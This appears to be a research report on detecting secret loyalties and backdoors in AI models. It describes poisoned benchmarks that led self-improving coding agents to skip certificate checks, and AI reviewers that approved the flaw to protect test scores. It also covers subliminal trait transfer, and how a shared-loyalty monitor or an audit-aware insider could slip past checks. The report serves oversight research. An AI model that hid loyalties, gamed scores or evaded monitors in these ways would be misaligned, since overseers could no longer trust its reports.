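A company that gives all four jobs to one model gives that model the position Jia Tan held at xz, where one contributor could write the code, influence its tests and publish the release. Splitting the jobs among copies of the model doesn't solve this, because the copies have the same weights.

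### Coding agents that kept a security flaw

*Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) shows that a flaw can survive several generations of AI agents improving themselves. The paper studies three experimental coding agents: the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), Hyperagents and the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM). Each agent tests itself on a benchmark (a set of programming tasks), then proposes and makes changes to itself. Agents that score well usually become the starting point for the next generation.

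The language model inside each agent stayed fixed throughout. Only the instructions and software tools around it changed, and its weights did not.

Roesner and Kohno imagined an attacker who could supply the benchmark but could not tamper with the agent or its model. They prepared a clean benchmark and a matching poisoned one that pushed the agents towards one security flaw. The flaw was failing to check the certificate that a web server uses to prove its identity. A program without this check still works, but someone who intercepts the connection can impersonate the server.

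After several generations, the researchers gave the evolved agents ten new tasks that neither required nor hinted at the flaw. Each agent tried every task three times.

| Agent | Language model | Vulnerable solutions after the poisoned benchmark | After the clean benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 of 30 in both runs | 0 of 30 in both runs |
| SICA | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 of 30 in one run | none reported |
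| Hyperagents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 of 30 in both runs | 0 of 30 in both runs |
| DGM, altered prompt | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 of 30 in both runs | 0 of 30 in both runs |
| DGM, altered prompt | gpt-oss-120b | 0 of 30 in both runs | 0 of 30 in both runs |
| DGM, altered prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 30 in both runs | none reported |

The attack worked on SICA and Hyperagents without changes to their own prompts. The clean runs show that the poisoned benchmark, rather than repeated self-modification itself, caused the flaw.

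The DGM resisted the attack until the researchers rewrote the prompt it uses to diagnose its weaknesses, which an attacker in their scenario could not have done. Its original instructions were to look for general improvements instead of fixes for particular tasks. Roesner and Kohno think this protection was accidental, since the DGM's designers apparently weren't thinking about security. Even with the altered prompt, only one of the three models produced vulnerable solutions. In one run, gpt-oss-120b built a tool that was unsafe by default but never used it.

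Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted in the DGM and failed in the other two systems. A good result for a model in one agent is therefore weak evidence of how the same model will behave in another. The researchers caution that they varied agents and models together, so they can't say exactly which feature made the difference.

The flaw also appeared in tasks that were mainly about something else, such as installing a software package or looking up a city's coordinates. Unevolved agents wrote no vulnerable code in 15 attempts, while the contaminated ones wrote it in 10 to 15 of 15. A second poisoned benchmark, aimed at a check on digital signatures, worked less reliably. Vulnerable code appeared in 15 of 48 solutions for SICA, 35 of 48 for Hyperagents and 43 of 48 for the altered DGM.

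#### The reviewers that approved it

SICA already had a safeguard in which three AI reviewers, each with a different prompt, examined every proposed change. In the runs with Qwen, all three endorsed skipping the certificate check in every case. They objected to the change's complexity and asked about testing, but did not ask about security.

The run with Sonnet 4.5 is more troubling. The agent called its own rule a "security anti-pattern" and proposed a more cautious version, but the committee replied only that the guidance should be simpler, and the harmful rule survived to the final agent.

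Roesner and Kohno then added a fourth reviewer with instructions to veto anything insecure. In the first generation, the reviewer approved the change, reasoning that the flaw would be confined to test environments and that the agent would otherwise fail its tests. Half the solutions to new tasks were then vulnerable. In the next generation, the reviewer refused to trade security for a higher score, and all the solutions were safe. This was a single experiment with one model, but it suggests that a dedicated reviewer can help, and that the reviewer shouldn't see, or at least shouldn't weigh, the score the change is meant to improve.

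#### Training on clean tasks afterwards

To see whether the flaw would fade, the researchers took one contaminated agent from each system and let it evolve for four to ten more generations.

| Tasks used for further evolution | Altered DGM | SICA | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean version of the original benchmark | 28 of 30 vulnerable | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| General security benchmark | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
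| Benchmark designed to remove this flaw | 8 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

The clean tasks had no effect because code without the check passes them just as well. The general security benchmark failed even though the researchers had added a task on certificates. Only tasks written with knowledge of the flaw helped, and a developer who doesn't know what an attacker planted can't write them. Even with such tasks, only Hyperagents deleted the harmful instruction entirely.

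Roesner and Kohno present their experiment as a modern version of Thompson's attack. But Thompson's compiler actively inserted the backdoor into each new copy of itself, while the agents in their experiment kept a bad instruction because nothing in their later tasks penalised it. A loyalty that doesn't hurt a model's performance on ordinary work could persist for the same reason, even if the model has no plan to preserve it.

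It doesn't show that a loyalty would pass from one set of weights to another. The contaminated instructions were ordinary text, which an auditor could read, compare with the original and delete. One of them openly told the agent to skip the check. The company could also easily go back to the uncontaminated agent. An auditor can't read, compare or delete a loyalty in a model's weights this way, and a company couldn't undo it as easily.

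### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model can also inherit a trait through subliminal learning, in which it acquires the trait by training on another model's output, even when that output has nothing to do with the trait. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) attributes the discovery to Cloud and colleagues. In their experiment, a teacher model that preferred a particular animal, such as owls, wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers filtered out any reference to the animal and trained a student model on the rest. The student came to prefer the same animal.

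The effect seemed to require that both models started from the same weights. Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical reason. A student that learns to imitate a teacher's outputs adjusts its weights in small steps. If the two models started with identical weights, then under certain conditions each step moves the student in a direction aligned with the changes that gave the teacher its traits. The student therefore picks up some of the teacher's other traits, whatever the outputs are about.

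*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) similarly argues that, to turn a pattern of numbers back into the teacher's bias, the student must have the same internal structures that produced the pattern from the bias. A model with a different history would lack those structures. This explanation fits Cloud and colleagues' experiments, in which transfer between unrelated models failed.

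In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) later passed a hidden preference between different model families through ordinary text, so the models don't always need to share a base.

Tang and colleagues also tested it with number sequences, using small open models. The Pythia family suits this test because it includes versions that differ only in their starting weights or in the order of their training data. The researchers compared each student with controls trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference, and counted how many students were more likely than every control to name the animal.

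| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| The same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer between unrelated models was usually slight, but the largest gain between two Pythia models that shared neither property was 61.1 points. Some models were good teachers but poor students, or the reverse, so an auditor can't assume that transfer will be equally weak in both directions.

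The models had at most about a billion parameters, and the trait was a preference for an animal. The main lesson for an AI company is that a model is most likely to pass on a trait when it writes training data for another version built on the same base. Using a model from an unrelated lineage instead should reduce this risk, though it may introduce some of that model's own traits.

Many companies train a student directly on the probabilities that a teacher assigns to each possible next word, which carry more information than finished text. Tang and colleagues found that preferences passed more consistently this way, and with less training. A few hundred different texts produced about 90% of the transfer that 20,000 did. The student wrote the texts itself, and software screened them for mentions of the animal the teacher preferred, so a person reading them would have seen no sign of that preference.

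#### From a favourite animal to a loyalty

*Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that subliminal learning can pass on learned skills and backdoors, as well as tastes, through unrelated data. In one experiment, a student model's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. The researchers could not match that accuracy by giving the original model a system prompt, which suggests that the student had inherited something more complicated than an instruction.

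A strategic loyalty would be even more complicated. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out a gap in the experiments on preferences. The teacher always favoured the thing in question, so nobody could tell whether the student had inherited the preference or had only become more likely to think of that thing. Similarly, a model might mention a politician more often without being loyal to that politician.

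The same paper describes work by Schrodi and colleagues, who found that the signal depends mostly on a small number of places in the data where teachers with different traits would have written different words or numbers. When the researchers excluded these places from training, the transfer largely disappeared. But finding them requires a second teacher without the trait, so the method helps most when an auditor already has a clean reference.

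Inheritance of this kind would probably weaken with each generation. The students in *Beyond Owls* never matched their teachers. If each generation kept 60% of a trait's strength, only about 8% would remain after five generations. A loyalty would then disappear unless an insider renewed it, or a model became capable enough to reinforce it on purpose through the data and grades it supplied. The second possibility would resemble Thompson's attack much more closely, but no experiment has yet demonstrated it.

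### Why use AI auditors at all

Leaving auditing to people would be impractical, even though earlier models may be compromised, because AI agents make too many decisions for people to review. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August, according to Mint, and the company analysed more than a billion of their decisions that month. A person who spent ten seconds on each decision would need about 1,400 working years to review a billion.

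Anthropic relies on automated monitors. One checks every action before the agent carries it out, and it blocked about one in 47,000 actions. Another examines transcripts afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review. About 50 of the most serious cases reach a person each week.

This arrangement lets a small staff supervise an enormous amount of activity, but automated systems decide almost everything the staff see. If a monitor shared a loyalty with the agents, it could protect them by ranking the relevant transcript just below the top 50, without having to hide any evidence.

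There is reasonable evidence that AI reviewers find faults that people miss. Anthropic ran an automated Claude reviewer on past changes to its code and estimated that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website. Skilled engineers had let all of those bugs through. The company also says its model Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software within weeks.

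However, those faults were accidental and in readable code. AuditBench's auditing agent had mixed results finding planted behaviour, and usually failed on the models hardest to audit.

Choosing an auditor involves a trade-off between ability and independence. A company's most capable model may be the best at investigating, but it probably shares data, tools and perhaps a base model with the model under audit. An outside auditor may be less capable. In Hyperagents, Roesner and Kohno tried three open-weight models, and none could usefully improve the agent. Only Sonnet 4.5 could. An audit is a different task, but it also requires long, autonomous work.

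A weaker auditor might still be good enough. In an experiment that Anthropic describes, Claude agents looked for ways to let a weak model supervise a stronger one. They tried to close the gap between the weak model's performance on its own and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, and the agents closed 97% after a combined 800 hours of work.

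The method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models, and people had chosen the problem and the scoring. But AI agents had designed the method, which was meant for supervising AI. If companies adopt such methods, auditors will have to check the methods as well as the models.

### Double-compiling without an exact match

Diverse double-compiling tests a compiler by rebuilding it with an unrelated one. To apply the same test to an AI model, an auditor would have to retrain it, replacing the other models that helped to train it.

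Suppose model A wrote training data and graded answers for model B, and the auditor suspects that A is loyal to somebody. Replaying B's training won't settle the matter, because a faithful replay will reproduce the effects of A's data and grades. The auditor can instead repeat B's post-training with an unrelated model, T, in place of A, and compare the rebuilt model with B.

A clean compiler passes Wheeler's test with an exact match, but the rebuilt model will have different weights from B even if every model involved is clean. There is no single correct set of training examples for T to write, or correct way for it to rank two good answers, so the auditor can compare only how the two models behave.

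This replaces a yes-or-no test with a statistical one. Suppose B recommends a certain company's product in 55% of evenly balanced comparisons and the rebuilt model does so in 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the auditor needs about 1,560 comparisons from each model. An AI auditor can easily run that many, but it first has to think of testing for that company.

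A difference also doesn't show which model caused it. A may have biased B towards the company, or T may have biased the rebuilt model away from it. The auditor could repeat the exercise with a third, unrelated model. If that result matches T's, A is more likely to be the cause. But repeating the post-training of a large commercial model even once would be expensive.

A cheaper option is to leave B as it is and use T only to audit it. T still doesn't have to be completely clean, which is one of the most useful properties of double-compiling. If T is secretly loyal to a different principal, it has no obvious reason to protect B's principal. T might falsely report that B is compromised, especially if their developers compete, but it can be required to supply the conversations that support its report, and anyone with access to B can rerun them.

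Nobody can check a clean verdict in the same way. When T's report lists no findings, the auditor can rerun every conversation and still not know what T didn't try. The auditors' independence therefore matters most when they all agree that a model is clean.

### Three auditors with the same blind spot

Suppose three AI auditors each catch half of all loyalties. If they fail independently, the chance that all three miss a given loyalty is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%.

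Now suppose that a shared flaw blinds all of them to one loyalty in five, and that each still catches half of the rest. They miss all of the first group, which is 20% of the total, and 12.5% of the remaining 80%, which is another 10%. Together they miss 30%. (Each auditor's own success rate has fallen to 40% here. If each made up for the flaw by catching more of the other loyalties, so that it still caught half overall, the three would miss about 24%.)

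| Auditors | Loyalties missed if all fail independently | Missed if all share the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 30% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 20.1% |

Adding more auditors with the same flaw can never bring the figure below 20%. Replacing one of the original three with an auditor that lacks the flaw lowers it to 20%, about as much as adding seven more flawed auditors would. The new auditor catches half of the loyalties that the others can't detect.

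SICA's review committee shows that three reviewers may add little over one. Its members had different prompts but apparently ran on the same language model, and in the runs with Qwen, none of the three objected to an insecure change.

Using models from different companies should help, but probably by less than their separate names suggest. Developers collect much of the same public text, so something planted on the web can reach several companies' models. They also train on text written by other companies' models, sometimes deliberately and sometimes because it is common on the internet. Many smaller companies build their products on the same few open-weight models, so two brands may be using versions of the same model. Auditors may also share a testing tool, such as Petri, and therefore miss the same scenarios.

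Models can have the same weakness without inheriting it from each other. Qwen and Claude Sonnet come from different companies, but both turned a shortcut for one benchmark into a general habit of writing insecure code. Similar training methods may have taught both to put a high score ahead of security when security wasn't mentioned. However, the two behaved differently in the altered DGM, so they don't always fail in the same way.

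It is unclear how large the overlap between models is for secret loyalties. If one insider plants a narrow loyalty in one company's post-training data, a competitor's model seems unlikely to share it. Data that many developers use is a more worrying source of overlap. So is any weakness in the standard auditing methods, because an attacker can study those methods in advance.

Combining different kinds of checks is one way to limit the overlap. A program that counts how often a grader favours each company has no training data, so it can't inherit a loyalty, although someone could tamper with it. People can also examine a random sample of cases that no model has ranked. Roesner and Kohno cite simulations in which even limited human supervision greatly reduced the decline in safety as agents modified themselves.

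A developer could also record which models wrote data, graded answers or reviewed code for each release, and what those models had learned from. An outside auditor could then look for an auditing model that does not appear in that history. Because so much text on the internet is machine-written, it may be impossible to find a recent model with no connection to the release, and the auditor may have to use the least connected model that can do the job.

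## Measuring an audit with planted faults, and reading a clean result

Even an independent auditor can miss a loyalty. When the auditor reports finding nothing, a customer needs to know the audit's detection rate, which is how often the same audit would have caught a loyal model.

### Why past discoveries don't give a detection rate

You can't calculate the share of backdoors that reviewers catch from records of known backdoors, because those records leave out every backdoor that nobody found. Suppose reviewers stopped 20 backdoors before release and users discovered 10 more afterwards. Based on the record, reviewers seem to catch two thirds. If another 70 remain undiscovered, the true rate is 20%, but the record is the same.

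*On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software*, by Wu and Lu at the University of Minnesota, estimates how often Linux kernel maintainers catch use-after-free bugs, in which a program goes on using memory it has already released. It compares the bugs that maintainers blocked during review with those that got through and were found later. By this measure, the maintainers caught 56.6% of a baseline group, but only 19.4% of the bugs that involved several parts of the kernel running at once. Wu and Lu call these figures upper bounds because nobody could count the bugs that were still undiscovered.

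Much less is recorded about deliberate backdoors. Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli write in *Not In My Git Yard* (2026) that known attempts to put backdoors in widely used open-source projects "were stopped only by luck and manual review". Because undiscovered attempts can't be counted, calculating a detection rate requires planting faults and counting how many are found.

### How to run a planted-fault test

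The people who plant the faults should be independent of both the auditors and the team whose work is under review. Before the test, they should seal a list of everything they plant. The list lets them score the auditors fairly. It also protects the company from an insider who is caught planting a real backdoor and claims it was part of a test.

The planters also need to confirm that each fault works, or they may count a harmless change as a miss. *CyberDual* (2026), a study of AI agents attacking and reviewing software, does this well. It fixed the set of working attacks before any review began, so all three reviewers faced the same ones. A separate grader then ran each attack against the original code, the altered code and the code after review. The equivalent check for a loyal model is to show that it favours its principal in conversations it was not trained on.

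Some of the models should be clean, because otherwise an auditor could get a perfect score by accusing every model. The auditors also shouldn't know how many are clean. If they know that exactly half have a planted loyalty, they can rank the models by how suspicious they seem and accuse the top half, which they couldn't do with a single model from a real developer.

A test should give auditors the same advance information they would have in the situation it represents. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) reports a study with two stages. In the first, fourteen machine-learning practitioners had 15 minutes to examine clean and backdoored versions of the code that defines two AI models, and to choose the version of each they preferred. The researchers then told them that a backdoor might be present, described roughly what it would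 do, and gave them five more minutes to look for suspicious lines. The first stage resembles everyday code review, and the second resembles an audit with a good tip. An auditor looking for a secret loyalty is usually somewhere between the two, because they know that a loyalty may exist but not what it does.

The scoring rules should define what counts as finding a fault. In *CyberDual*, reviewers sometimes repaired the code without naming the planted lines in their report. In an audit for tampering, the auditor should get credit only for identifying the loyalty and providing evidence that someone else can check.

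### How reviewers have done on planted faults

*An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues, 2013) tested human code reviewers this way. According to a later paper republished by HackerNoon, the study had developers look for vulnerabilities planted in a web application called Anchor CMS. The developers were relatively ineffective, even though they were reviewing specifically for security.

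*Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger experiment with 146 participants, most of them software developers. Each reviewed a change of about 140 lines to a program that manages employees' holidays. The change contained one of two security flaws. One was an SQL injection, a well-known flaw that lets a user send commands to the database through an ordinary text field. The other was a missing check on a number, which let users benefit by entering a negative value.

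The participants first reviewed the change without knowing that the study was about security. The researchers then warned them that the change contained a vulnerability and invited those who had missed it to look again.

| Planted flaw | Reviewers | Found before the warning | Found after the warning | Never found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 80 | 52 (65%) | 13 | 15 |
| Missing check on a number | 66 | 14 (21%) | 7 | 45 |
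| Total | 146 | 66 (45%) | 20 | 60 |

(The paper's text gives 18% for the missing check, but its own counts make it 21%.)

Both flaws had the same underlying cause and a similar fix, so the difference in how often reviewers found them suggests that reviewers mostly recognise what they have seen before. If so, review is less likely to catch a new kind of attack. Participants who reviewed code often, or who thought about vulnerabilities when writing it, did better. Years of professional experience made no significant difference.

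A quarter of those who missed the flaw found it after the warning. Many said they had been looking for ordinary mistakes and needed a reminder to think about security. However, the experiment had no group that looked again without a warning, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra time. We also can't tell how many warned reviewers would have reported a vulnerability that didn't exist, because there was no clean version of the code. Several participants did say they had mistaken an ordinary bug, which the researchers had also planted, for the security flaw.

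Automated reviewers have scored higher in recent tests. In *CyberDual*, Claude Code caught 85% of the attacks with Sonnet 5 and 88% with Opus 4.8, and Codex with GPT-6-Sol caught 91%. But all three missed the same 28 attacks, which matters if a company relies on several AI auditors to catch each other's misses. The reviewers tended to miss attacks when they didn't read the planted lines or didn't run the changed code. They also often missed attacks that imitated the project's real fix or were hidden among genuine maintenance work.

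Kokkonis and colleagues tested Lily, a tool that looks for backdoors by fuzzing. They ran it 20 times on each of 63 backdoored changes, some real and some made for the study. *Not In My Git Yard* reports that Lily detected the backdoor in 90% of runs on individual commits and 83% of runs on whole releases. Lily detected every backdoor in at least one of its 20 runs, but for one program's releases the detection rate was only 39%. The researchers attribute such low rates to older, less developed testing setups for some of the programs. A tool's average detection rate can therefore hide programs on which it performs badly.

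None of these figures applies directly to secret loyalties. Reviewers in all these studies had code to read or run, and a planted vulnerability is much more definite than a slant in a model's advice.

### The hypocrite commits affair

Wu and Lu also planted faults in a real project, the Linux kernel, without telling its maintainers. In August 2020 they used false identities to email patches that seemed to fix small problems but were meant to introduce use-after-free bugs. They called these patches "hypocrite commits", and their paper describes three, each changing fewer than five lines. They planned to reveal the flaw as soon as a maintainer approved a patch, and to supply a correct fix, so that no planted bug would reach users.

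The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board investigated in 2021. *Trust and the Linux kernel* (Kroah-Hartman, 2025) goes through the patches one by one. Maintainers accepted one, but it was correct because the researchers had misunderstood the code they were trying to break. Another repeated an earlier attempt to fix a known bug, and a maintainer rejected it immediately. Maintainers recognised that two more were wrong and suggested better solutions. The fifth was supposed to be a genuine fix, but it came from a computer set up for the experiment, and maintainers ignored it because the author's name was invalid.

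The board concluded that maintainers had rejected every patch that contained a deliberate vulnerability. Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, complains that the paper left this out. He writes "Our development model works!" and adds "We got lucky".

His second comment seems closer to the truth. Only three patches contained a planted flaw, and a maintainer can reject a patch without noticing that it is dangerous. The board also had kernel developers re-examine 435 commits from the university. Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* reports that 349 were correct, 39 still needed fixing and later commits had already fixed another 25. The remaining 22 no longer mattered, predated the research group or were removed at the author's request. Kroah-Hartman puts the incorrect share at about 20%, which seems to include those 22; without them, it is about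 15%, or 64 commits. The mistakes in these 64 appear to have been accidental, yet all had passed review, and 39 were found only because the affair prompted a second review.

Few people defended how the researchers ran the test. They had not asked for consent, and volunteers spent time reviewing the patches and advising a contributor who didn't exist. Wu and Lu argued in the paper that they were studying a process rather than individuals, and the university's ethics board had exempted the work from review as human research. Kroah-Hartman says the exemption appears to have come only in December, after the experiment. Wu and Lu (2021) withdrew the paper in April, admitting they should have worked with the kernel community before starting.

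The affair also damaged trust in the university's honest work. When other poor-quality patches arrived from the university in April 2021, Kroah-Hartman suspected another experiment and said the kernel should reject the university's submissions until the matter was settled. The university said these patches were sent in good faith. Cook (2021), in *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident*, accepted that one of the kernel team's messages should have distinguished deliberate flaws from accidental ones more clearly.

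The researchers said in an open letter, reproduced in AskWoody's *Linux banned University of Minnesota for sending buggy patches*, that if they had asked permission, the maintainers would have been on the lookout. The experiment by Braz and colleagues suggests this worry was reasonable. But people can know about a test without knowing when it will happen. Maier (2021), in *Malicious commits to Linux kernel as part of university study*, suggested recruiting willing maintainers and locking the sabotaged code in escrow, to be revealed after a set period. A reader commenting on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) pointed out that companies that send staff fake phishing emails have a senior person's approval and terms of employment that cover such monitoring. The kernel's rules now allow active research on developers' behaviour only if the developers opt in.

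An AI company could do much the same. Its reviewers could agree to unannounced tests during the coming year, with someone outside their team approving each one. The planters should work on a copy of the model or dataset that nobody can release by accident. Reviewers might be more careful knowing tests are possible, which would inflate the measured detection rate. If the company keeps running the tests, though, that extra care is a lasting benefit.

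### What a pass does to the odds

A detection rate alone doesn't give the chance that a model is clean. The calculation also needs the chance that it was loyal before the audit, and the share of clean models that the audit passes. If these are π and c, and the detection rate is s, the chance that a model is loyal after passing is:

π(1 − s) / [π(1 − s) + (1 − π)c]

The numerator is the share of all models that are loyal and pass the audit. The denominator is the share of all models that pass, whether loyal or clean.

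Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 models are loyal (π = 2%) and that the audit passes 95% of clean ones. If the audit detects 40% of loyal models, 12 of the 20 pass, along with 931 of the 980 clean ones. A model that passes therefore has a 12 in 943 chance of being loyal, or about 1.3%. If the audit detects 90% of loyal models, only two of them pass, and the chance falls to about 0.2%.

Nobody knows the true value of π, and 2% is only an example. The table shows how the result changes with π when c stays at 95%.

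| Chance of loyalty before the audit | After a pass, if s = 10% | If s = 40% | If s = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.09% | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| 2% | 1.9% | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 19.1% | 13.6% | 2.6% |

A clean result from a weak audit should change people's beliefs only slightly. Someone who thought there was a 20% chance that an executive had tampered with the model should still be worried if an audit that catches 40% of secret loyalties finds nothing. An audit that flags clean models as often as models with secret loyalties provides no information, however many it flags.

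False alarms matter more when a model fails the audit than when it passes. In the example with a 40% detection rate, the audit flags eight loyal models and 49 clean ones, so a flagged model has only a 14% chance of being loyal. Auditors should therefore investigate a flagged model further before anyone makes an accusation.

### How little a small test establishes

These calculations treat s and c as known, but auditors have to estimate both from tests, which are often tiny. If all four of the August hypocrite commits count as planted faults, maintainers caught three, or 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from 19% to 99%. At a true rate of 19%, maintainers would still catch at least three of four about one time in 40, and at 99% they would miss at least one about as rarely. Leaving out the patch that turned out to be correct changes the result to three of three, but the interval still extends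 down to 29%.

The range is so wide that the formula is of little use. If an audit had caught three of four planted loyalties, passing it could lower the chance that a model has such a loyalty from 2% to anywhere between 1.7% and 0.02%.

A run of failures is just as easy to overinterpret. A technique that reveals a loyalty in 10% of attempts will still fail in 30 independent attempts about 4% of the time (0.9^30), so 30 failures with no successes are consistent with a true success rate of up to about 10%. A technique with that rate might be useful to an auditor who could make several hundred attempts.

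The attempts also have to be independent. When Lamerton and Roger supplied the start of their loyal models' answers, the 30 failures on each model came from only ten prompts. If repeating a prompt always gives the same result, those are ten independent attempts, which is consistent with a success rate of up to about 26%. Lily's 90% detection rate comes from 260 runs on 13 backdoored commits. The runs give a good estimate of how reliably Lily finds those 13 backdoors, but a much rougher one of how it would do on other backdoors.

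To show with 95% confidence that an audit catches at least 90% of loyalties, the auditors would have to catch 29 out of 29 planted ones. To show that it catches at least 99%, they would have to catch 299 out of 299. Each planted loyalty should be different and needs its own training run, so tests of that size would be expensive for large models. Auditors could do most of the testing on smaller models, but they would have to argue that the results also apply to the large ones.

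### When the planter knows the audit

A large test can still overestimate an audit's detection rate if its planted faults are easier to find than a real attacker's would be. Suppose an audit catches 90% of four kinds of loyalty but only 20% of a fifth. A test with equal numbers of each would give a detection rate of 76%. An insider who knew the audit would choose the fifth kind and have only a 20% chance of being caught. With π at 2% and c at 95%, the chance of loyalty after a pass would then be 1.7%, compared with 0.5% if the detection rate were 76%.

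The insider can also test versions of a backdoor against the audit and plant only one that passes, as a chip attacker could with FANCI. Even if the audit catches 90% of versions, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten will escape (1 − 0.9^10), assuming the results are independent. The flaws in Braz's experiment weren't designed to deceive anyone, so its results probably overstate how well the same reviewers would do against a determined attacker.

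The people planting the faults should therefore have the auditors' tools and written methods, and time to revise their work. The auditors can keep some tests secret and change them between audits. The planters should then run the exercise twice, once with the secret tests and once without, because those tests could leak.

A planter who knows the audit well may make the test too hard to represent a junior employee, who may know little about the audit, have access to only one part of the training process and need to avoid attracting colleagues' attention. A separate test with a less informed planter would give a better estimate for that case. The well-informed planter is more realistic for an executive or an intelligence service, but may still be too weak to represent the latter, since a research team is unlikely to match a state's time and money. Auditors should always report the detection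 rate with a description of the attacker it applies to.

### What an audit report should say

An auditor can measure s and c, but readers will have their own views of π. A government worried about a foreign intelligence service may start from a higher figure than a shop choosing a customer-service assistant. The report should therefore give the measured rates and let readers supply their own starting point. It should also identify exactly which files the auditors examined and what they couldn't see. A clean result for an imaginary model might read as follows:

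> The auditors examined the model weights, system prompt and compiled model whose hashes appear in the annex. They could inspect the model's internals and all its post-training data, but not the pretraining data or the grader used in reinforcement learning. They looked for loyalty to 25 named people, companies and states and found none. The annex describes two unexplained differences in how the model treats companies and includes the conversations needed to reproduce them. Before the audit, an independent team planted loyalties in 20 models of similar size and mixed them with 20 clean ones. The team knew the auditors' methods and had three months to evade them. The auditors identified 12 of the 20 loyal models (60%, with a 95% confidence interval of 36% to 81%) and passed 19 of the 20 clean ones (95%, interval 75% to 99.9%). They caught 11 of 12 loyalties with a narrow trigger, but only one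 of eight broad loyalties. A reader who put the chance of a loyalty like those in the test at 2% before this audit should now put it at about 0.9%. For a broad loyalty alone, a 2% chance would fall only to about 1.8%. These figures do not apply to people, companies or states outside the list, or to attackers with much greater resources than the test team. The developer paid for the audit but did not choose the auditors or edit this statement. The result no longer applies if the developer changes any of the listed files.
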